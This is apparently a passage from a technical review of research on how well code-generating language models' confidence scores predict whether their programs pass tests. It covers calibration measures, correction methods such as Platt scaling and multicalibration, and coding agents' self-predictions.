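| HumanEval | 164 | 23.2% | 47.2% | 64.6% |
| MBPP | 880 | 29.1% | 61.8% | 72.0% |
| DyPyBench | 1,988 | 28.8% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| Defects4J | 120 | 0.0% | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| SStubs | 3,000 | 0.7% | 27.8% | 20.3% |

CodeGen2 often just repeated the buggy line, so the calibration results for repair cover only the other two models.

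### Exact match against passing tests

On DyPyBench, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original line 24% of the time but passed the tests 33% of the time. Spiess and colleagues report that about half of the passing lines differed from the original, so exact match would have counted them as wrong.

Some lines matched the original exactly and still failed, which Spiess and colleagues traced to "flaky" tests, whose results depend on things like network conditions or the order of execution. They put such failures at 6.89% of the matching lines, but this doesn't fit their other figures. It would mean that 22.3% of all lines matched and passed, and 10.9% passed without matching. The second group would then be a third of the passing lines, not half. The figures agree if 6.89% is a share of all completions, but then 29% of the matching lines failed. In that case the pass rates understate how often the models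 were right, and the models look somewhat more overconfident on DyPyBench than they were.

### The confidence measures

Two of the measures, sequence probability and average token probability, are the product and the mean of the token probabilities.

For stated confidence and the true/false probability, the researchers showed the model its own code and asked about it. A model can divide its probability among "True", "true" and other tokens, which makes P("True") too low, so they also computed a normalised version:

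normalised true/false probability = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

As a baseline, the study used the number of characters in the output, rescaled so that the shortest output in the dataset scored 0 and the longest scored 1.

When a model didn't give its confidence as a number, the researchers asked again up to three times and recorded 0.5 if it still gave none. Values of exactly 0.5 made up 4% of the total for GPT-3.5, 10% for CodeGen2 and 14% for Codex. Leaving these out lowered the skill score of uncorrected stated confidence by 0.11 on average, so the fallback had made stated confidence look slightly better than it was.

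### Uncorrected results

The next table gives the ECE and then the skill score for GPT-3.5.

| Confidence | DyPyBench | HumanEval | MBPP | Defects4J | SStubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.15, −0.03 | 0.63, −1.70 | 0.71, −2.50 | 0.28, −0.63 | 0.25, −0.50 |
| Average token probability | 0.46, −0.87 | 0.23, −0.18 | 0.14, −0.09 | 0.73, −3.39 | 0.69, −2.94 |
| True/false | 0.16, −0.13 | 0.37, −0.47 | 0.38, −0.64 | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.04, −0.01 |
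| True/false, normalised | 0.15, −0.15 | 0.19, 0.01 | 0.16, −0.11 | 0.24, −0.30 | 0.23, −0.34 |
| Stated confidence | 0.42, −0.92 | 0.22, −0.24 | 0.17, −0.17 | 0.60, −2.72 | 0.53, −2.09 |
| Length | 0.46, −0.99 | 0.15, −0.03 | 0.16, −0.10 | 0.60, −2.43 | 0.60, −2.26 |

Spiess and colleagues summarise the ECE as ranging from 0.09 to 0.73, which is the range for sequence and average token probability across all three models. The true/false probability had lower values on repair, down to 0.02 for Codex on SStubs.

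These low values are less impressive than they seem. The skill score for Codex on SStubs was only 0.03, so its confidence was hardly more useful than the base rate. The best uncorrected skill score in the study was 0.05, for GPT-3.5 on Defects4J, where the model fixed 23 of 120 bugs. Of the 65 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure, excluding the length baseline, only four had a positive skill score and 60 had a negative one. For GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the length baseline had a lower ECE than any of the five real confidence measures.

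Stated confidence also barely separated working code from broken code, with an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.60 for every model and dataset. On line completion, sequence probability and average token probability did better, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.68 for all three models.

Even so, a high average token probability overstated how often the code was correct. Of the line completions where it exceeded 90%, only 52% passed the tests. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to complete a function that clears scheduled jobs, either all of them or only those with a given tag. It wrote a plausible line that keeps every job whose tag differs from the given one, with an average token probability of 91%, but the line was a known bug.

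### Why calibrated tokens don't make calibrated programs

Codex was well calibrated on single tokens, as its training would suggest. If a model's probability for each next token exactly matched the chance that a programmer would write it, multiplying these probabilities would give the chance that the programmer writes the exact text. The sequence probability would then be calibrated for exact match, but not for passing tests.

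The results fit this account. Spiess and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected measures were well calibrated only for exact match on line completion. This can't be true of average token probability, which was about 0.79 on GPT-3.5's lines although only 24% of them were exact matches, so they presumably mean sequence probability.

Many different programs can pass the same tests, and a model splits its probability among them, as it does among different wordings of an answer. A long function can be written in more ways than a single line, which helps explain why the ECE of GPT-3.5's sequence probability was 0.15 on lines but 0.63 and 0.71 on functions.

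Average token probability tends instead to be too high. A single uncertain token, such as a comparison sign, can decide whether a line works, yet it barely lowers the average. Repair is an extreme case because most of the corrected line is copied from the faulty one, so the model can predict nearly all of it. GPT-3.5's average token probability therefore had its highest ECEs, 0.73 and 0.69, on the two repair datasets.

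Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, make the same argument about edits to existing code, where most tokens involve no real decision. They propose using the probability of the least probable token instead. They acknowledge that a low probability can also mean that several choices would have been equally correct. This can happen with variable names, for example.

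### Rising and falling ECE on HumanEval

The three models' pass rates differ most on the function problems. On HumanEval, models with higher pass rates have higher ECE when confidence is the sequence probability, and lower ECE when it is the average token probability. The paper doesn't give the mean confidence, so the table below includes an estimate. It assumes that sequence probability was too low in every bin and average token probability too high. Mean confidence is then the pass rate minus the ECE for sequence probability, and the pass rate plus the ECE for average token probability.

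| Model | Pass rate | Sequence: ECE | Sequence: mean confidence | Average token: ECE | Average token: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2 | 23.2% | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Codex | 47.2% | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

By either measure, mean confidence hardly changed. Giving every program the same confidence reproduces both trends, with each ECE within 0.04 of the published value. If every program had a sequence probability of 0.01, the ECEs would be 0.22, 0.46 and 0.64. With an average token probability of 0.86, they would be 0.63, 0.39 and 0.21.

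The published Brier scores support the assumption behind the estimates. If every program had the mean confidence in the table, the scores for sequence probability would be 0.23, 0.45 and 0.63, close to the published 0.23, 0.44 and 0.62. The scores for average token probability would be 0.61, 0.37 and 0.28, close to the published 0.60, 0.34 and 0.27.

The models solved more problems, which moved the pass rate away from a confidence near 0 and towards a confidence near 0.9. Neither trend is therefore evidence that the confidence values got better or worse. A researcher who used only one of the measures could have concluded that better code models are much worse calibrated or much better calibrated, depending on the measure.

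The other datasets fit the same explanation. On MBPP, the ECE of sequence probability rose from 0.29 to 0.60 and 0.71 across the three models, while that of average token probability fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and 0.14. On DyPyBench, the pass rates were all between 29% and 33%, and the ECE of average token probability was also nearly constant, at 0.50, 0.50 and 0.46.

Ranking ability improved for some confidence measures. On HumanEval, the AUROC of sequence probability was 0.44 for CodeGen2, 0.70 for Codex and 0.77 for GPT-3.5, although its ECE got worse. The AUROC of the true/false probability rose from 0.39 to 0.65 and 0.73 across the same models. Average token probability showed no such trend, at 0.67, 0.71 and 0.61. CodeGen2 solved only 38 of the problems, so its values are imprecise, but the increase of 0.33 for sequence probability is too large to attribute to chance.

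This improvement can't be attributed to size either. Spiess and colleagues describe CodeGen2 as a smaller model, but the three models also differ in training data and post-training, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-3.5. The study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of size, and it includes no model family at more than one size.

### Four newer code models of about the same size

The same pattern can appear without a difference in scale. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four instruction-tuned code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of the earlier problem sets with stricter tests. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that require functions from 139 software libraries. The table gives the mean average token probability, which combines the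 paper's separate figures for passing and failing programs, followed by the pass rate.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.96, 34% | 0.92, 46% | 0.96, 7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.95, 70% | 0.94, 66% | 0.91, 21% |
| OpenCoder | 0.95, 78% | 0.92, 71% | 0.93, 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.94, 71% | 0.89, 66% | 0.92, 8% |

Confidence stayed between 0.89 and 0.96 while the pass rate ranged from 7% to 78%. On HumanEval+, the gap between confidence and pass rate was 0.62 for CodeLlama and 0.17 for OpenCoder, although the models have almost the same size and confidence. This is firmer evidence than the HumanEval calculation for the older models because the means come from published figures and need no assumption about the direction of the errors.

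Passing and failing programs also had very similar confidence. On HumanEval+, their average token probabilities differed by about 0.01 for every model. In one example, the task was to check whether any two numbers in a list are close together. A correct program compared every pair and a wrong one compared only adjacent numbers, but their average token probabilities were similar.

Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 measures that use the generated code, including entropy, agreement between samples and another language model's assessment. The best measure varied by model and dataset, and even the best had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Using only the least confident tenth of the tokens helped a little in some cases. CodeLlama's mean probability for those tokens on HumanEval+ was 0.70 in passing programs and 0.65 in failing ones.

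On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder were more confident in their failures than in their successes, and none of the most confident tenth of either model's programs passed. This result needs some caution, because Qwen2.5-Coder passed less than half as often as DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench, although the two had similar pass rates on the other two datasets. The drop could come from a fault in how the researchers prompted the model or extracted its code. A program that fails for that reason may well have a high token probability, and it would be weak evidence of how well the model can recognise its own mistakes.

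Before any correction, the skill scores were as poor as in the older models. Rathnasuriya and Yang calculated them for each model on MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, using two measures based on token probability and two based on entropy. Only one of the 32 scores was positive, at 0.03.

The study also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two of the models on MBPP+. Instruction tuning raised OpenCoder's average token probability on failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 and had a similar effect on passing ones, so its AUROC stayed close to chance. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures, but its AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Post-training can therefore raise a model's confidence without reducing its ability to rank passing programs above failing ones.

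### Stated confidence in more capable models

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems with tests. They propose improving confidence by using a model's record of past successes and failures, but they also measured ordinary stated confidence. As in Shen's experiment, mean confidence is at most the pass rate plus the ECE.

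| Model | Pass rate | ECE | Sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.257 | 0.97 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 0.109 | 1.00 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 81% | 0.167 | 0.98 | 0.736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 0.055 | 0.91 | 0.789 |

The newer Gemini model had less than half the ECE of the older one, but its higher pass rate can explain the whole improvement. The pass rate rose by 18 points and the ECE fell by only 15, so confidence probably rose slightly as well. The newer model's stated confidence was also worse at ranking correct programs above wrong ones, so someone choosing between the two by ECE would have picked the model that gives less warning of a wrong program.

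Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed fewer tests than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its ECE was half as large and its AUROC was the highest of the four models. If its mean confidence had been 0.97, its ECE would have been at least 0.12, so the improvement is in its confidence values. This isn't evidence about the effect of size, because the developers of three of these models don't publish parameter counts.

Confidence isn't completely fixed, either. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* has results for a model trained with GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning.

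In this 2026 paper, the model passed the tests on 85% of HumanEval+ problems with an ECE of 0.086, and on 34% of the problems in a recent version of LiveCodeBench with an ECE of 0.396. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its pass rate plus its ECE, or about 94% on HumanEval+ and 73% on LiveCodeBench. Its confidence would then have fallen by about 20 points on the harder problems, less than half the 51-point drop in its pass rate.

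### Confidence that code is secure

Code can pass its functional tests and still be open to attack. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write Python code for 100 security-critical tasks. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six sampling temperatures, for a total of 36,000 programs. A program counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and withstood the benchmark's attacks. Between 5% and 17% of programs were secure, depending on the model and temperature.

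Confidence based on token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.80 for the two models that provided them. Adding the share of secure programs to this ECE gives a mean confidence of roughly 0.95, about the same as for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.25 to 0.26 for Gemini, 0.41 to 0.42 for Qwen and 0.46 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini.

Part of the error in stated confidence comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but the researchers counted a program as insecure if it failed them. Suppose 20% of programs pass the tests and half of those are secure. The correct answer to the prompt is 0.5, but only 10% of all programs count as secure, so a model that always answered 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.4.

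The models were even more overconfident about whether their code worked. The ECE for functional correctness was 0.42 to 0.44 for Gemini, 0.55 to 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.77 for Qwen. The problem with the security question doesn't affect these figures, so they are better evidence of overconfidence. Siddiq and colleagues found even higher security ECEs on tasks in whole repositories.

GPT-4o-mini's low ECE when it had to list possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence is another case of the base-rate trap. Its ECE fell from 0.55 at a temperature of 0 to about 0.07 at high temperatures, but the share of secure programs hardly changed, so mean confidence must have fallen from about 0.70 to 0.15, close to the base rate. At a temperature of 1, the Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.107 from always answering with the base rate.

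### Measuring uncertainty by running the code

*Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty from how programs behave, because tests depend on what a program does and token probabilities depend on how it is written. The method samples 100 programs for a problem, runs them all on up to 20 inputs and records how often each pair of programs behaves the same way. It doesn't require the correct outputs.

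The agreement between programs i and j is an entry W_ij in a 100-by-100 matrix. Dividing the matrix by N, the number of programs, gives eigenvalues λ_k that add up to 1. The uncertainty score is

U = −Σ λ_k × ln(λ_k) / ln(N)

If the programs fall into groups that agree completely within each group and never between groups, the eigenvalues are the fractions of programs in each group. The score is 0 when all 100 programs behave identically, 0.15 when they split into two equal groups and 1 when no two agree. It measures disagreement rather than the probability of being correct, so it must be converted into a probability before ECE can be calculated.

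Ren and colleagues tested eight models on code completion, synthesis, repair and translation between programming languages. The rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the pass rate was between −0.50 and −0.99, where −1 would mean that more uncertainty always went with a lower pass rate. A measure based on token probabilities had almost no correlation with the pass rate (−0.03 to 0.10).

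The strongest correlations partly follow from how the score and the outcome are defined. The paper describes the outcome as a yes-or-no result for each problem, but a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't be stronger than about −0.87 when the scores are all different, so the outcome must be the share of the sampled programs that passed. Programs that pass usually behave alike, so if 95 of 100 pass, the score has to be low. This also explains why, on HumanEval, the correlation strengthened almost in step with accuracy, from −0.70 for a Mistral model that passed 37% of the time to −0.99 for GPT-4.1-mini, which passed 94% of the time. The score may look better on more capable models simply because they are right more often.

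Separating problems that a model could solve from those it couldn't was harder, with an AUROC on HumanEval that ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. Ren and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passed, so a problem could count as solved even if the one program a developer sees is wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models wrote many different correct programs, so variety stopped being a sign of error. Running the code fixes this problem because programs that look different but do the same thing count as agreeing. However, it can't detect a mistake that all the programs share. One HumanEval problem asks for the even digits between two numbers, but DeepSeek-Coder's programs consistently returned even integers, including 10 and 12. The model's uncertainty score was only 0.05, although none of its programs passed.

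Having the model write its own tests may not help with such mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a program's behaviour with the program's chance of passing tests the model writes. The two should be equal in a consistent model, but the paper finds that they differ in current frontier models. Even if they were equal, a model that had misread "digits" as "integers" could make the same mistake in its tests.

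An independent check is more useful than a model's own uncertainty. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues compared five uncertainty measures on three small code models. The true/false probability, combined over several samples, correlated most strongly with correctness, and the other four correlated weakly. Using uncertainty to decide when to correct a program lowered the pass rate in 11 of 12 configurations, by 3 to 10 points. Correction based on verification raised it by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and by 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench, with the largest gains for the weakest models.

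## Correcting the confidence of code generators

Spiess and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the confidence of all three code generators, and also gave one of them solved examples before it judged its own code. Platt scaling can't improve ranking ability, so any other method that raises the skill score measured after rescaling has probably added information about which outputs are correct.

### Platt scaling in five folds

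Fitting and testing a correction on the same outputs would overstate how well the correction works. Spiess and colleagues therefore split each dataset at random into five parts, fitted the two parameters of Platt scaling on four of them and corrected the fifth. They repeated this until every part had been corrected.

Rescaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of that drop is due to the base-rate trap. Rescaling can move every output close to the base rate, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". Of the 65 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure, 34 had a skill score of zero or less after rescaling, and only 19 reached 0.05. The table gives the skill scores after rescaling for CodeGen2, Codex and GPT-3.5, in that order.

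| Confidence | DyPyBench (lines) | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.08, 0.09, 0.07 | 0.00, 0.11, 0.15 | 0.00, 0.06, 0.07 |
| Average token probability | 0.07, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.03, 0.14, −0.02 | 0.00, 0.12, 0.00 |
| True/false, normalised | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.14 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.11 |
| Stated confidence | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.01, −0.02, −0.05 | 0.00, −0.01, 0.02 |

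On line completion, the three models were almost equally good after rescaling. On whole functions, only GPT-3.5 gained much from judging its own code. On program repair, no measure had a skill score above 0.05.

For GPT-3.5, the rescaled skill score was closely related to AUROC, but ECE was not. This makes sense because rescaling removes the error in the overall level of confidence, so the rescaled score mostly reflects ranking ability.

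The skill score of the rescaled sequence probability depended more on the criterion for correctness than on the model. It was between 0.38 and 0.43 when a line had to match the original exactly, and between 0.07 and 0.09 when the line had to pass the tests.

### How much data Platt scaling needs, and whether it transfers

Spiess and colleagues also fitted the correction on random samples of different sizes. It could take more than 64 examples to get a positive skill score and a lower ECE, and the results kept improving as the samples grew into the hundreds. Each example needs a known outcome, which for code usually means running tests.

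A correction fitted on one task can be reused on a similar one. GPT-3.5's normalised true/false probability had an average skill score of 0.14 on HumanEval and MBPP when the correction was fitted on the same dataset, and 0.12 when it was fitted on the other. Both datasets consist of short Python functions, and the model's pass rates on them were fairly close.

A correction fitted to line completion failed badly when applied to whole functions. For sequence probability, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28, and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. GPT-3.5 solved about 68% of the function problems on average, so if the corrected confidences were too low throughout, their mean was about 0.14. Length is the likely cause, because whole functions normally have a sequence probability near zero, which would suggest an error in a single line.

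### Solved examples in the prompt

For the second kind of correction, Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, each correctly labelled true or false, and asked it to label a new one. They chose the five either at random or with BM25, a search method that finds texts with many words in common and gives rare words more weight. Each cell gives the skill score before and after rescaling.

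| Examples in the prompt | DyPyBench (lines) | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.14 | −0.11, 0.11 |
| Five at random | −0.29, 0.00 | 0.12, 0.16 | −0.03, 0.16 |
| Five similar ones | 0.08, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.00, 0.14 |

On line completion, random examples made the raw values worse and added nothing after rescaling. Similar examples raised the rescaled skill score from 0 to 0.15, the best result on this dataset. Rescaling alone couldn't have done that, so the similar examples must have supplied information. On functions, random examples also helped, and after rescaling they worked about as well as similar ones.

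The similar examples may have been informative partly because all the lines came from the same 50 projects. If the closest matches often came from the same project as the line being completed, their outcomes could show that the project's code was hard to complete or that its tests often failed. The method would then help less in a new project. It also needs a large collection of past completions with known outcomes. Spiess and colleagues suggest that a coding tool could build one by logging test results or whether users accept its suggestions.

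### Twenty-four million suggestions in a code editor

*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) used logs of this kind to test Platt scaling in real use. It analysed 24.8 million suggestions that developers saw in their code editors during the first half of 2025, on about 760,000 devices. The suggestions were in Java, Python or Kotlin and came from Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model from the software company JetBrains. Developers accepted 26% of them. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

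The researchers fitted a general correction on a separate set of about 20,000 pieces of code. They hid a stretch of each piece, had the model fill it in, and measured how similar the result was to the hidden code. They then applied the correction to the logs, where the outcome was whether the developer accepted the suggestion.

ECE fell from 0.301 to 0.092, and the skill score rose from −0.558 to −0.015. The corrected confidence was much closer to the acceptance rate, but still slightly less useful than assuming a 26% chance of acceptance every time. Correcting each language separately improved the results a little for Python but made them slightly worse for Java and Kotlin.

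Part of the problem was that the correction was fitted to similarity to hidden code rather than to acceptance. An ECE of 0.092 means that the squared gap between confidence and acceptance averaged at least 0.092², or about 0.008. Removing that gap would lower the Brier score from 0.195 to about 0.187 or less, a skill score of at least 0.03. A correction fitted to acceptance could therefore have beaten the base rate, though perhaps not by much.

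Koohestani and colleagues then gave each developer a personal correction. They started from the general correction, used it to predict the outcomes of a batch of suggestions, and then refitted it to what the developer had done. The average skill score was 0.020, with 0.009 for the least active users and 0.024 for the most active. A separate correction for each combination of developer and project needed more data. Its skill score was −0.040 with little activity and 0.012 with a lot.

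These gains are small and uneven. The personal skill scores had a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.107, so the correction probably did worse than the base rate for many users. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing how often each person accepts suggestions, because always predicting that rate would have done nearly as well. The mean skill score implies that this would have given an average Brier score of about 0.169, compared with 0.166 for the personal corrections.

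### Acceptance as a stand-in for correctness

Koohestani and colleagues point out that a developer may reject correct code after thinking of a better solution, or accept wrong code and fix it later. Acceptance is therefore a different outcome from passing tests.

Suppose half of all suggestions are correct, and developers accept 45% of the correct ones and 7% of the wrong ones. They then accept 26% overall, as in the logs. A model that gave every suggestion its true 50% chance of being correct would look overconfident by 24 points when measured against acceptance. Even someone who knew which suggestions were correct could at best predict a 45% chance of acceptance for correct suggestions and 7% for wrong ones, for a skill score of about 0.19. A low skill score at predicting acceptance is therefore weak evidence that confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

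Acceptance may still be the right outcome for deciding which suggestions to display. It is a poor substitute for correctness when deciding how carefully to review code, because accepting a plausible bug counts as a success. The developers whom Koohestani and colleagues interviewed preferred explanations to numerical scores. In a survey, 153 professionals gave coloured warnings a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5.

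### Separate corrections for different kinds of problem

A single correction can make confidence accurate on average but wrong for every kind of problem. Suppose half of a model's programs are in Python, where 80% are correct, and half are in Rust, where 40% are. A confidence of 0.6 in every program is calibrated overall but off by 20 points in each language. Changing it to 0.8 for Python and 0.4 for Rust raises the skill score from 0 to 0.17, although all programs in the same language still get the same confidence.

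Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each of several groups, which may overlap. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) groups programs by complexity, length and programming language. It tests three open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The models write ten solutions to each of 5,714 problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests.

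The main method finds the group and confidence range with the largest error, weighted by the number of programs affected. It fits a correction similar to Platt scaling to those programs only, then looks for the next-largest error. It stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves. A simpler method uses linear regression to add a fixed amount to the confidence for each group a program belongs to.

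Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, the average skill score was −0.73 before correction, 0.15 after Platt scaling, 0.35 with the main method and 0.36 with the simpler one. The paper's abstract gives the gain over ordinary calibration as 0.37, but these averages imply about 0.20. The simpler method did just as well as the main one, so most of the gain probably came from knowing the groups rather than from the repeated corrections.

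Programming language was the most useful single grouping. On a benchmark with 40 languages, Qwen3-Coder's typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) between confidence and accuracy in Rust was about 0.75 before correction. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.50, and the main method reduced it to 0.19. For Python, the three values were 0.25, 0.23 and 0.16. Platt scaling left a large gap for Rust because it used the same curve for every language.

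The largest gain, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, needs some caution. The skill score was 0.19 with Platt scaling and 0.76 with the main method. But Campos and colleagues report that when GPT-OSS failed, it had usually produced no runnable code, and that when there was code, about 91% of its programs were correct. Since they measured length on the code they extracted, the missing programs may simply have fallen into the shortest group. A developer would notice a missing program without any confidence score. Without GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, the average gain over Platt scaling falls to 0.15.

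For Qwen3-Coder on the same benchmark, the gain remained when Campos and colleagues excluded answers without code. The main method had a skill score of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for a standard correction that ignores groups. With the standard correction, averaging token probabilities over the whole output gave a skill score of 0.28, while averaging over the code alone gave 0.12, so the text around the code apparently contained useful evidence about whether the program was right.

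### The least probable token in code revision

Platt scaling did little to improve calibration on program repair in Spiess and colleagues' study. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the confidence measures and proposed using the probability of the least probable token instead. They tested this measure with 14 instruction-tuned models on three tasks: fixing ordinary bugs, fixing security flaws and responding to code reviewers' comments. Depending on the task, a revision counted as correct if it matched the reference, brought the code closer to the reference or satisfied an automatic code checker. None of the tasks used tests to judge correctness.

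On ordinary bugs, the lowest token probability was better than averages over all tokens at ranking exact matches above other revisions. After Platt scaling, it also had a lower Brier score than the averages for every model. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the Brier scores imply a skill score of about 0.32 for the lowest token probability and 0.02 for the average token probability.

The 14 models include six pairs that share a family but differ in size, so this is one of the few code experiments that provide evidence about the effect of scale. The table lists the share of exact matches on the bug-fixing task, followed by the skill score of the least probable token after Platt scaling. The skill scores are calculated from rounded Brier scores, so differences of up to about 0.05 may be due to rounding.

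| Models | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | 32.9%, 0.28 | 34.5%, 0.20 |
| CodeLlama, 7 and 70 billion | 32.3%, 0.13 | 40.5%, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 72 billion | 26.6%, 0.23 | 27.9%, 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 and 32 billion | 28.8%, 0.32 | 32.8%, 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-LLM, 7 and 67 billion | 13.6%, 0.06 | 35.3%, 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 and 33 billion | 30.5%, 0.20 | 38.0%, 0.24 |

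The larger model in each of the six pairs was more accurate at fixing bugs, but its skill score was higher in only three. Greater size therefore did not consistently make this confidence signal more informative.

The results on review comments show that a higher skill score after rescaling doesn't always mean more information. Averages over all tokens generally ranked revisions better than the least probable token did, but had higher (worse) Brier scores after Platt scaling for almost every model. This is probably because Lin and colleagues applied logistic regression to the probabilities themselves instead of their logits, with a penalty on large slopes. The averages fall in a narrow range near 1, so mapping 0.96 to 0.3 and 0.99 to 0.7 takes a slope of about 56 on the probabilities but only 1.2 on their logits. The penalty makes the steeper slope hard to reach, so the averages looked less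 useful than they were.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the single correction by grouping revisions by the similarity of their code, instructions and confidence, then fitting a separate Platt correction to each group. This made little difference on ordinary bugs but helped on review comments. For the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with progress towards the reference as the criterion, ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.08 and the skill score rose from about −0.10 to 0.11. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the reported results use whichever grouping settings did best on the calibration measures.

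### Finding the wrong lines from a model's activations

Low confidence in a whole program doesn't show a reviewer which lines to check. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, estimated the probability that each line was correct. They had GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solve programming problems. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. A line counted as wrong if the smallest successful repair changed it. In one of GPT-4o's programs, the only fault was a comparison operator.

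They trained probes on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters to predict which lines would survive the repair. For programs written by GPT-4o, the activations therefore came from a different model processing the finished code.

They compared the probes with three other signals: the lowest token probability in the line, the model's stated confidence in each line, and agreement among samples. For the third, the model wrote five more programs, and the confidence in a token was the share of them that kept it. The first two columns give the skill score for lines before and after Platt scaling, with all four datasets combined. The last gives the rescaled scores for GPT-4o and Qwen on RepoCod, a set of tasks from popular GitHub projects. For that column, the probes were trained only on the other three datasets.

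| Confidence in a line | GPT-4o | Qwen | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | −0.34, 0.03 | −1.18, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.01 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18, 0.17 | −0.72, 0.10 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.13, 0.13 | 0.01, 0.13 | 0.19, 0.13 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion | 0.17, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.08, 0.04 |
| Probe, 7 billion | 0.16, 0.22 | 0.29, 0.33 | 0.05, 0.01 |

On familiar kinds of problem, the probes were the best signal and needed almost no rescaling, because they had learned from labelled lines. Most of that advantage disappeared on unfamiliar data. When Gros and Devanbu left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probes on it, the skill scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.20 before rescaling and from 0 to 0.20 after it.

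Part of the drop may come from how the scores were calculated. When the datasets are combined, a probe can gain skill by identifying which dataset a line comes from, since some datasets have many more wrong lines than others. This doesn't help within a single dataset. Even so, agreement among samples, which needs no training apart from rescaling, was clearly better than the probes on RepoCod.

The probes' ranking of answers transferred from code to text better than their level of confidence did. Gros and Devanbu applied a probe trained on GPT-4o's code to 1,200 ordinary text answers, some of which contained invented facts. The probe was overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.72, and after rescaling on the new data its skill score was 0.07.

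The lowest token probability was almost useless here, although it worked well for fixing bugs in Lin and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that a known bug has few good fixes, while a new program can be written in many equally good ways.

### Which corrections add information

Ordinary Platt scaling only rescales the confidence scores. Few-shot prompting with random examples also did no more than this on line completion, since the skill score after rescaling stayed at zero. Retrieved examples, problem groups, personal acceptance rates, agreement among samples, and probes on familiar data all add information. The probability of the least probable token also adds information when it ranks outputs better, as it did on ordinary bugs.

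Much of the added information describes the situation, such as the programming language, project or developer, rather than the particular program. It can be very useful for deciding how much code to review, but less useful for choosing between two programs for the same problem. It can also become outdated when the situation changes, so a team starting a new kind of project needs fresh outputs of known correctness before it can rely on the corrected values.

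## Coding agents predicting their own success

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, receiving the result of each step before choosing the next. Fixing one bug in a large project can take dozens of steps and change several files. The token probabilities of the final code are then weak evidence of whether the fix works, because that also depends on earlier steps, such as finding the real cause of the bug. Researchers therefore usually ask the agent to state the probability that the whole task will succeed, and judge success by running tests on the finished code.

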